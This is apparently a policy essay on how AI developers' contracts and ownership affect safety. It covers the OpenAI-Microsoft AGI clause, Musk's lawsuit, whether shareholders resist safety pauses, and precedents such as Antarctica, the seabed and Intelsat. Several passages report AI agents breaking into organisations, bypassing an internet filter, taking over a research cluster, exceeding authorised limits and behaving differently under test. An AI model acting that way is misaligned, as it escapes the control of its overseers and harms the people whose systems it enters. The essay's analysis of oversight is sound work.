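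| OpenAI's sales through other cloud companies | Restricted | Allowed for all products |

The expert panel could reject a false declaration, but under the announced terms only OpenAI could start the process. If OpenAI had built AGI and not declared it, the panel would have had nothing to verify. The companies didn't announce who would choose the panel or what tests it would use.

An early declaration would still have helped OpenAI by ending Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's payments. OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue. That revenue was more than $20 billion in 2025, so a year of payments was worth at least $4 billion and would grow with sales. Delay helped OpenAI only if it wanted to avoid a quarrel or the public attention that a declaration would bring. Microsoft again did best if OpenAI never declared AGI, though Microsoft now had less to lose.

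Microsoft's research rights covered models that OpenAI kept for internal use, and those rights would have ended once the panel verified AGI. Although Microsoft was a business partner and not an inspector, this would have reduced what any outside company could learn about OpenAI's most powerful systems, which could have made things more dangerous. The terms also allowed Microsoft to use post-AGI models only "with appropriate safety guardrails", but did not specify who would decide what was appropriate.

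### What the nonprofit exchanged

The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time, and the caps on investors' and employees' returns were removed. Whether this was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. In the table below, the capped claims of investors and employees are assumed to total $100 billion, and the Foundation is assumed to keep its 26%.

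| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part with the caps | Foundation's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.9 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit now does better than under the old structure if OpenAI is moderately successful, and much worse if it is spectacularly successful. The cap, like the Windfall Clause, was meant for spectacular success, when it would have left the nonprofit with far more than the 5% that OpenAI suggested in 2026 for a public fund. The cap compares less well if the limits had kept growing. With $570 billion of capped claims, the nonprofit would have done better under the old structure only if the total exceeded about $770 billion.

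GeekWire describes the Foundation as a minority shareholder in a company it once controlled, but SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that the nonprofit remains in control. The two descriptions needn't conflict, because a minority shareholder can control a company if the company's rules let it choose the board. The early promise about decision rights was kept more fully than the one about income.

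### The clause disappears

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. On 27 April they dropped both. Under the new terms, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", according to Microsoft's announcement. Microsoft will no longer pay OpenAI a share of what it earns from OpenAI's models.

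Press accounts disagree about whether Microsoft's licence continues after 2032. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reported that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence after that year, while The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* described a licence through 2032. The companies' wording supports The Decoder. Both published the same terms, which extend the licence "through 2032" and make it non-exclusive immediately. They announced no right that continues afterwards, though the full contract could contain one. On the published terms, Microsoft would have to negotiate again for 2033.

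Microsoft and OpenAI have replaced an event that was hard to recognise with dates that anyone can check. Neither company now gains anything from the other by declaring AGI early or late, or by never declaring it. This removes one reason for OpenAI to exaggerate what its systems can do and for Microsoft to understate it. But the dates don't depend on capability, so Microsoft can sell AGI if OpenAI builds it in 2028 and may have no right to it if OpenAI builds it in 2033.

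### Musk's lawsuit

The trial that made the 2019 contract public was about an earlier promise. Elon Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, when it was only a nonprofit. He sued in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that his lawyers argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, and that OpenAI breached it when it turned to making a profit. He wanted the court to remove Altman, reverse the recapitalisation and award damages of up to $134 billion, or $150 billion in some reports.

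Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk acknowledged in court that no contract set the terms of his donation. He had relied on OpenAI's stated mission and its corporate charter. OpenAI replied that his gifts came without conditions and that he had once supported a for-profit company, provided he controlled it.

On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed these claims, including one against Microsoft. An antitrust claim was still unresolved. The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk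 appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

The verdict therefore shows how hard it can be to enforce a promise that a company changes gradually, not that developers may ignore early promises. OpenAI added a capped-profit company in 2019, took billions from Microsoft over the next four years and removed the caps in 2025. Someone who sues after the first step may not be able to show much harm yet, but waiting for the last may mean missing the deadline to sue. Musk argued in court, reasonably, that suspecting someone might steal your car is different from having it stolen, but he didn't persuade the jury.

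State officials had more influence than the donor. California's attorney general spent months negotiating with OpenAI over the recapitalisation, and the company agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. A written promise would be easier to enforce if it named somebody outside the company who could sue, as the Windfall Clause does, and if each later change started a new time limit for suing.

### Impossible to define, or simply sold?

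One explanation for the end of the AGI clause is that nobody can define AGI well enough for a contract. The companies first defined it by comparison to human work, then reportedly added a profit figure, and finally asked experts to decide. They probably would not have kept changing the method if the first definition had been clear.

But contracts often contain vague standards. Judges and arbitrators regularly decide whether a company took reasonable care or whether a loss was serious enough to cancel a merger. The panel would have made similar judgments, with more technical knowledge. The companies removed the panel after six months and never announced that it had considered a case, so there is no evidence that it couldn't have worked.

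The other explanation is that OpenAI traded away its rights under the clause because it wanted money and freedom more. The timing supports this. In October 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to the recapitalisation, and it gave up the power to decide alone when AGI had arrived. In April 2026 it needed Microsoft's consent to sell through Amazon. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google. Microsoft was reportedly considering legal action over a $50 billion arrangement with Amazon, and The Decoder relays a report that the Amazon plan set off the negotiations. Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* concluded that OpenAI clearly valued more computing above "whatever AGI meant". Someone familiar with Microsoft's position told the press that Microsoft had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty".

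The vague definition probably made the sale easier. Suppose a valid declaration would move $50 billion from Microsoft to OpenAI. If OpenAI sees a 30% chance that a court would uphold a declaration, the clause is worth $15 billion to it. If Microsoft puts the chance at 50%, it would pay up to $25 billion to remove the clause. Any price between the two leaves both companies better off by their own estimates. Microsoft's wish to plan ahead would raise the most it would pay.

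But even if both companies had known exactly when AGI would arrive, OpenAI could still have given up the clause because it preferred Amazon's computers in 2026 to exclusive control of a system some years later. So the second explanation is stronger, and the difficulty of defining AGI mostly affected what OpenAI got in return. We don't know how much it got for the clause alone, because the companies exchanged several rights at once.

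### What a trigger could measure

A trigger should measure whatever makes the change of rights necessary. If the purpose is to share unusually large gains, the parties can sensibly use profit or market value and don't have to define intelligence. If the purpose is to limit who can use or release a dangerous system, they need to know what the system can do and whether its operators control it. Outside testers could check whether the system can do a month of AI research without help or break into a well-defended network. They could also check whether a skilled team can steal it and whether it follows instructions when it has a chance not to, a check OpenAI would have failed in July 2026.

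The two purposes also call for different amounts of evidence, so one declaration of AGI cannot serve both. Suppose that pausing a safe system by mistake costs $2 billion and releasing a dangerous one costs $200 billion. The operators should pause as soon as the chance of danger exceeds about 1%. For a transfer of $50 billion between two companies, a mistake in either direction costs one of them $50 billion, so it makes sense to wait until AGI is more likely than not to have arrived.

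If crossing a capability threshold would save or cost a developer billions, the developer has a reason to make its system look stronger or weaker than it is. Developers know their systems far better than any panel does, so they could probably influence the result. It would be safer if the tests changed only decision rights and access rights, and payments depended on financial accounts or dates. The companies would still resist a test that could delay a product, but they would have less to gain from cheating than if the result also decided who owned the revenue.

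The developer also shouldn't be the only one that can ask for a test. Outside evaluators, a government or a partner could have the same right. That right would have to cover unreleased models, because a company might otherwise keep its strongest system for internal use and never be found to have reached the threshold. A fallback date would help if the testers couldn't agree. Microsoft and OpenAI's October 2025 agreement set one for Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research, which would have ended after 2030 even without a verdict on AGI.

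The two companies could cancel the AGI clause whenever both wanted to, so better tests would not have saved it. If a trigger is meant to protect the public, the contract could require a third signatory, such as a state attorney general or an independent foundation, to approve any change to it. That would also slow useful amendments. Tests of AI go out of date quickly, and a third signatory that distrusted both companies might refuse to approve new ones.

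## Do owners make it harder to stop?

A contract can require a laboratory to pause when tests reveal a danger, but the people who have to carry out the pause may own part of the laboratory. People who want AI under control before ownership is divided fear that these owners will resist. Even well-meaning owners might, because a pause costs them money immediately, while most of the harm it prevents would fall on others.

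### Who pays for a pause

Suppose a laboratory is worth $1 trillion, and its safety staff ask for six months without new models. The delay would help rivals and take 5%, or $50 billion, off the company's value. It would also cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. A disaster would wipe out the company and do another $19 trillion of damage to everyone else.

Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth $200 billion to the world, four times what the pause costs. But shareholders get only $10 billion of that benefit, and they lose $50 billion from the pause. They would gain only if the pause cut the risk by more than five percentage points, while the world as a whole would gain from a cut of more than a quarter of a point.

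Shareholders can't lose more than their shares, so victims would bear any damage the company could not pay for. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic incident might do so much damage that the company could not insure against it, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

Some owners have more reason than others to resist a pause. An employee with most of her savings in the company, and a chance to sell next month, could lose a house by agreeing to wait. A partner with access rights may have built data centres for a model that now won't arrive on time. An investment fund has less reason to resist if it also owns businesses that a disaster would hurt. For example, it might own 1% of the laboratory and 1% of other businesses that would lose $4 trillion in a disaster. If a pause lowers the laboratory's value by $50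 billion, the fund loses $500 million. If the pause also makes the disaster 1.25 percentage points less likely, it saves the fund $500 million on average, so the fund breaks even. If the fund also owns the rivals that gain customers during the pause, it makes money overall.

Shareholders sometimes want more caution than managers do. Activist investors at Meta tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, but the company resisted. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the concerns, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* in The Straits Times.

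If this account is right, owners are likely to accept a pause fairly readily when the danger is mainly to the company, such as a lawsuit or a stolen model, and to resist one when the danger is mainly to outsiders.

### OpenAI's staff in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave, according to Fortune (2026), and within five days OpenAI had agreed to his return.

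The employees had money at stake because OpenAI was arranging a sale of staff shares at a valuation of $86 billion, about three times its value that spring. Buyers were unlikely to pay that price for a company in chaos, so anyone hoping to sell had a reason to want the crisis over quickly. If the employees had carried out their threat to leave, their shares would have become almost worthless, but Microsoft had offered to match the pay of anyone who moved there.

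On *The TED AI Show* in 2024, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, gave several reasons why employees signed the letter. She said some were about to make a lot of money from the sale, but others loved their team or feared losing their jobs, and people were afraid to oppose Altman. The board had also told employees very little about why it dismissed him. Employees with no shares might well have signed the letter too.

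Nobody had asked OpenAI to stop anything. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for a few days before Sam Altman returned, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The crisis is good evidence that staff and investors can defeat a board that has the legal power to decide. It is weaker evidence that they would do so to prevent a pause, though a board that ordered one would depend on the same staff to carry it out.

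### The pledge that Anthropic changed

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

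In the same month, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The commentary *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that the company had loosened its policy in steps, each at a higher valuation. In October 2024 it replaced some numerical limits with more qualitative ones. In response, SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and then to 1.7 a year later.

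The timing is suggestive, but Anthropic's valuation was rising quickly throughout these years, so almost any policy change would have coincided with a higher valuation. According to the same commentary, the original policy also contained an escape clause, so Anthropic had given up less than many people thought.

Competition explains the new wording more directly than ownership does. A charity with no shareholders might have written the same exception if it believed the world would be less safe with its rivals ahead. But the two causes are hard to separate at Anthropic, because it stays ahead by spending investors' money, and those investors expect a return that depends on its staying ahead. SaferAI's lower scores don't seem to have bothered investors much, since the company's value rose by more than $900 billion after the first lower score.

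### The pauses of August and September 2026

Six months after removing the pledge, Anthropic did pause some of its work. Anadolu Agency had reported in July that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had stopped the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for several weeks. It had filed confidentially for its stock-market listing in June.

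OpenAI, which was also planning a listing, went further. After the Hugging Face break-in, it put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

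On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. Within days it announced that it would also pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

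OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision probably weakened OpenAI's competitive position. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic then clearly had the best model available, and would keep that position at least until OpenAI released version 6.2.

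These decisions disprove the strongest version of the claim, that owners with a great deal to lose never allow a pause. They don't show that ownership makes no difference, because in each case the company itself was partly at risk. Agents that break into other people's computers can bring lawsuits and investigations, and OpenAI's agents had also taken over one of its own research clusters. Few customers would pay for a model that ignores its limits. The planned listings may even have encouraged caution, because a company about to sell shares has a particular reason to avoid another scandal.

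The pauses also cost the companies fairly little money, because they interrupted training and testing but both companies could keep selling their existing models. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* notes that developers kept releasing new models during these months, even as their chief executives called for a slowdown. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra between its two pauses. These events don't show whether owners would accept a year's delay to prevent harm to strangers if there had been no recent scandal and a rival was close behind.

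OpenAI may also have had two reasons for delaying its own listing. Altman gave safety as the reason, but Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI planned to wait until 2027 to see how the market received Anthropic.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that caution could hurt its business. Its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", Yeni Şafak quotes the company as warning. Its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to the draft that Reuters saw. The company might also delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic might have to withdraw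 or retrain a model already on sale "at significant expense".

These warnings should make a pause somewhat easier. A shareholder who loses money when Anthropic delays a model will find it hard to claim in court that they weren't warned. But Anthropic did not promise to delay anything. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the company wrote that it could not assure investors it would achieve its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal business. If so, investors who read the filing may object more strongly when it does make them.

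Anthropic also conceded that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, CBS News reports. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which the company called "a significant limitation" on its ability to judge their safety. The company gave no figure for safety spending in the draft, but had said separately that safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research in a sample week in July. That share is close to the 5% that Gan assumes for laboratories in a race.

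The prospectus also shows that Anthropic's spending commitments put it under pressure that has little to do with shares. It has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, and it must pay most of this whether or not it uses them. Its revenue depends mainly on how much customers use its models, so slower growth could leave it short of cash or in default on its loans, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. More than 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, so a long gap between releases would leave it selling old models while still paying for new computers.

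Anthropic could afford to pause for a while. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, put its computing commitments at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, or $45 billion to $64 billion a year if the payments are even. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Even with no sales, that would cover the computing bills for two or three years, though not staff costs as well. So for the next year or so, Anthropic could survive a pause, and refusing one would be a choice about profit and position. That could change if Anthropic signs more contracts and spends its cash.

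The founders have large stakes. Each sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the listing price, each founder received about $280 million. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, kept about 237 million shares, worth nearly $20 billion. If a pause lowered the share price by 10%, he would lose about $2 billion on paper. If he keeps his pledge to give away 80% of his wealth, only about $400 million of that loss would be his own. The rest would reduce his donations, which a generous person might mind just as much.

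### Who has the power to order a stop

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public purpose. This lets them choose a costly pause without breaking their duty to shareholders, but doesn't require them to. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balance, so someone harmed by a reckless release couldn't use this law against the directors.

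The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to make the directors use that freedom well. Its five trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The chair, Neil Shah, comes from global health. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, appointed in January 2026, is a former justice of California's Supreme Court (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its members would need advice to judge a disputed test result.

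The trust can't order a pause or dismiss the chief executive. It can only elect and remove directors, who could then do either. In a forum comment, Kingston quotes Anthropic as saying that the trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes a board with three trust appointees and three other directors in October, when one of the trust's four seats was vacant. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Amodei would have decided if the board had split evenly over a pause that month.

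Unlike the trustees, the directors they appoint may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, held stock units worth about $780,000 at the listing price, and a charitable fund he set up had considered buying up to $300 million of shares. Another appointee, Chris Liddell, was linked to a proposed purchase of $3 million. These sums are small compared with the founders' holdings, but Liddell sits on the board's safety and risk committee, whose members could easily avoid any question of a conflict of interest by owning no stake in the company.

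A large majority of Anthropic's stockholders can override its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, calls this power a "failsafe." The required majority grows over time, because commitment should matter more as the technology becomes more powerful. Fortune reports that investors with such a majority could end the trust.

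Outsiders can't check how large a majority is needed to override the trust. Anthropic's charter in October contained no way to do so without the trust's consent, so loops infers that the mechanism is in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hasn't published. After the listing, the founders and employees appear best placed to use it. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, they can overrule the trust together. Employees get these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more say to people who won't keep the money, but they may still want their charities to receive as much as possible.

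The trust should become stronger when the founders leave. If the company that holds the founders' special share has fewer than three of them in it for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which that share and the employees' voting shares disappear. Until then, the trust is a better check on careless directors than on determined founders.

OpenAI's nonprofit has more direct powers than Anthropic's trust, which would have to replace a board before it could stop a product. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety and security committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk rules would allow it, according to a statement Delaware's attorney general issued in October 2025. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

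But the Foundation is also an owner. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation, a 10% fall in the company's value would have cost the Foundation $13 billion that it could have spent on charitable work. Almost the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began, so there was little separation between the Foundation and the company it supervised. The Foundation's powers also rest on an agreement with state officials that OpenAI might try to renegotiate. A critic told Fortune that it would not be surprising for OpenAI to ask for this if the structure stood in the way of a good price when the company lists its shares.

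The events of November 2023 are a warning for both companies. To stop a project, a board needs the legal right to do so and enough staff who will obey, and it needs to explain its decision before somebody else does.

### A government that owns shares

Many of the proposals for a public stake in AI companies would make the state, or a fund it creates, a large shareholder. A state is an unusual owner because it also has to care about people who would suffer in a disaster. Suppose the government owns half of the $1 trillion laboratory in the example, and half of the outside damage would fall on its citizens. The six-month pause would cost the government $25 billion, but on average it would save $5 billion in the value of its shares and prevent $95 billion of damage to its citizens. The government should therefore still want the pause, even though it ignores the danger to foreigners.

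Officials may not weigh the two figures this way. The $25 billion would appear in this year's accounts, while the $95 billion represents a disaster that probably wouldn't have happened anyway, so a finance minister who is short of money may consider only the $25 billion.

The US Minerals Management Service had this problem. It collected the government's income from offshore oil and also inspected the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, a national commission concluded that the agency's financial reason to promote drilling conflicted with its duty to keep drilling safe. The commission also blamed small budgets and a lack of technical expertise. The government put revenue and safety under separate offices after the explosion.

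A similar conflict has already arisen with AI chips. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for export licences. The government had restricted those chips for security reasons, so it would now earn money by relaxing its own rule.

A small stake would add little to the conflict, because federal tax already gives the government 21 cents of each extra dollar of profit. Owning the 5% of a company that OpenAI suggested would raise this to about 25 cents. Owning the half that Sanders wants would raise it to about 60 cents and give the government a much stronger interest in speed. These figures may understate the pressure from a fund that paid citizens directly, since voters would notice a smaller payment.

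In return, the state might gain information and influence. A government with a seat on the board could hear about a dangerous test before the public did. But a government that owns 5% of the company and has no seat learns little more than any other shareholder, and a regulator can require reports by law without owning shares.

People with influence over a company may also use it against caution. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received a golden share, which carries a veto over certain decisions but no income. That September, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company dropped the plan after the government threatened to use its veto. The government had no profit to protect, but it had jobs and voters to think about. A state with a veto over an AI company could likewise use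 it to keep running a project that the company's staff wanted to pause.

If a state does take a stake, it could at least separate the body that holds the shares from the one that decides whether a model is safe. A fund with non-voting shares would do this, as long as the safety regulator's budget didn't depend on the fund's returns.

### How to find out

The public mostly hears about pauses that happened, but learning whether owners prevent pauses requires knowing about the requests that were refused. Developers could record every internal request to delay a model, along with the decision and the reasons for it, and show the record to an outside auditor. If owners were the obstacle, companies would grant requests when the danger was to themselves and refuse them when a similar danger was mainly to others. If competition were the obstacle, refusals would depend on how close the nearest rival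 was, whoever owned the company.

Share sales offer another test. Insiders usually have to wait about six months after a listing before they can sell freely, and private companies arrange staff sales on known dates. If companies tend to announce delays and bad test results just after these dates and seldom just before, money is probably affecting the decisions. Somebody with OpenAI's records could also check whether employees with more stock to sell signed the November 2023 letter sooner than those with little or none.

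Anthropic's shares now have a daily public price, which makes a comparison possible within one company. If the price falls sharply after the company announces a delay, and later delays become shorter or rarer, that would support the claim that owners make it harder to stop. If the price hardly moves, owners may be less of an obstacle than managers assume. A single episode would prove little, because investors also learn from a delay that something went wrong with the model.

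The best evidence on whether owners make it harder to stop would be a long, expensive pause by a company that had suffered no scandal, over a danger mainly to outsiders. One such pause by a developer with public shareholders and a close rival would be stronger evidence than all the pauses of 2026.

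## Can the division be postponed or staged? Antarctica, the seabed, satellites and the Baruch Plan

If owners make a dangerous project harder to stop, creating fewer owners for now may help. Members of a coalition (developers, funders or states that pool resources or accept common rules) could agree now on safety and on a procedure for dividing the gains, then divide them later or in stages. Forethought suggests something like this for two great powers. Their first deal would cover only the resources they expect to use within, say, 20 years, and they would promise to negotiate over the rest near the end of that period, so neither would have to give up resources it can't yet value.

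Governments have previously tried to postpone or stage the division of Antarctica, the ocean floor, communications satellites and atomic energy. The Antarctic and satellite agreements achieved most of what their founders wanted. The plan for atomic energy failed within a year, and governments are still arguing over the ocean floor.

### Antarctica

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped, and in 1952 Argentines fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but reserved the right to make them later. In December 1959 these nine countries, along with Belgium, Japan and South Africa, signed the Antarctic Treaty (United Nations, *The Antarctic Treaty*, 1959).

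Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty postponed the question of who owns the continent. No country gave up its claim or had to recognise anyone else's, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one while the treaty lasts. Nothing a country does in Antarctica during that time counts for or against a claim. Building more research stations therefore doesn't strengthen a country's legal title, which removes a good reason to build them in a hurry. Countries that joined the treaty later still have some reason to build, because they get a vote only while they do substantial research there.

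The members imposed controls from the start, banning military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions. Any voting member can send observers to any station at any time, or fly over any part of the continent. All the voting members must agree to any change in the treaty. Since 1991 any of them could have called a review conference, where a majority can approve a change, but none has. Every voting member would still have to ratify the change, and if they had not all done so within two years, any member could leave on two years' notice.

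The treaty left out minerals. Forethought thinks that the signatories included the review partly because they didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be, and that this arguably made the treaty possible. In June 1988 the voting members adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under controls. Nineteen states signed it and none ratified it, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade. Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced in May 1989 that his country opposed all mining there, and France soon took the same position. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* describes how the members banned mining in 1991.

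This is probably the best historical evidence for waiting. The governments that accepted controlled mining decided against mining altogether little more than three years later. If they had handed out mineral rights in 1959, Hawke would have had to persuade the owners to give up their rights.

The mining ban has no end date. From 2048 any voting member can call for a review, but lifting the ban would require three-quarters of the voting members to ratify the change, including every state that had a vote in 1991. Rules for mining would also have to be in force. Some countries may already be preparing to mine. Daily Maverick (2024) maps Russian seismic surveys since the ban took effect, and the Centre for Eastern Studies' *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026) suggests that China may turn its attention to minerals after 2048. But geologists also carry out surveys for scientific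 reasons, so this is weak evidence of a race for minerals.

Requiring unanimity protects the freeze but also makes new safeguards hard to adopt. In May 2026 China and Russia blocked stronger protection for emperor penguins, although most other members wanted it, according to The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026). In an AI coalition with the same rule, one member could block a new test after an accident.

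### The ocean floor

Nodules rich in manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt lie on parts of the deep ocean floor. In the 1970s many people expected companies to start mining them within a decade or two. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, completed in 1982, set rules for sharing the gains before anyone had mined the nodules commercially.

The Convention created an International Seabed Authority to license miners. A company seeking a licence had to offer the Authority two sites of equal estimated value. The Authority would keep one for a developing country or for its own mining business, the Enterprise, and the company would mine the other. The company didn't know which site it would get, so it had no reason to offer a bad one. Under one payment option, the company would pay 5% of the value of its metals for ten years and 12% after that. Companies also had to be willing to sell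 their technology to the Enterprise. The Convention limited production to protect mines on land.

The United States voted against the Convention, and Britain and West Germany refused to sign it. Developing countries had most of the votes, while industrial countries had nearly all the technology and money. The United States also objected to the terms for renegotiation, which gave any country that expected to be outvoted a reason to stay out. A conference would review the system 15 years after commercial mining began, and three-quarters of the members could eventually impose changes on everybody.

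Governments rewrote the mining rules in 1994, shortly before the Convention came into force. They dropped the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits, the fixed payment rates and the majority's power to impose new terms. They also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Most industrial countries then joined, but the United States never has. The compromise was easier because metal prices had been lower than expected and nobody was close to mining, so less was at stake.

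The negotiators left the new payment rates for later, and members still haven't agreed on them. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). But its council left benefit-sharing, liability and environmental compensation unresolved in March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026). The Authority's annual session ended that summer without a mining code, and more than 45 countries now want a moratorium, according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026). Under the 1994 rules, a state that sponsors a miner can ask the council to finish the code within two years. Nauru did so in 2021, but the deadline passed in 2023 without a code.

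Meanwhile, the United States has started to issue its own approvals for seabed mining. President Trump's *Executive Order 14285* (2025) called leadership in seabed minerals a core national security and economic interest. American officials rely on a law that Congress passed in 1980 as an interim measure until a treaty took effect for the United States. According to the Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026), they treat seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas.

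The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries hold contracts with the Authority, applied to Washington instead. It first asked to mine about 25,000 square kilometres and later raised the area to about 65,000, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company said it expected a decision by mid-December, and that its shares rose 13% that morning. Firms that mine under an American permit face growing legal risks, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), but investors don't seem to regard those risks as decisive.

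In the same order, Trump also requested a report on whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism is feasible, according to a White House fact sheet. So the United States hasn't rejected sharing altogether. But its licence holders may already have the best sites by the time it discusses how to share.

The detailed formula for seabed mining in the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention kept out the countries with the technology. The looser terms of 1994 attracted most of them but didn't settle what companies would pay once they were ready to mine. The system has helped delay commercial mining, which still hasn't started, and scientists have used the time to study the ocean floor. But it never bound the United States, which is now the country most eager to begin mining.

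### Satellites

In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own and run a global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the terms in detail. The founders signed an interim agreement and promised to negotiate a permanent one. Members invested capital and paid to use the satellites, and they received a return on their investment and free access to the resulting inventions.

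Votes depended on how much each member was likely to use the system, judged at first by its international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1%, with a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. But on fourteen kinds of important decision it needed a further 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed the support of at least one European country. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision but couldn't block it permanently if Canada, Japan and Australia all voted with the United States.

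Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every continent by 1969. Talks on the permanent agreement ran from 1969 to 1971, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% and took management of the system away from COMSAT, the American company that had run it. They also made it easier for members to set up regional systems. The interim terms applied until the permanent ones took effect, so service didn't have to stop during the four years of bargaining and ratification.

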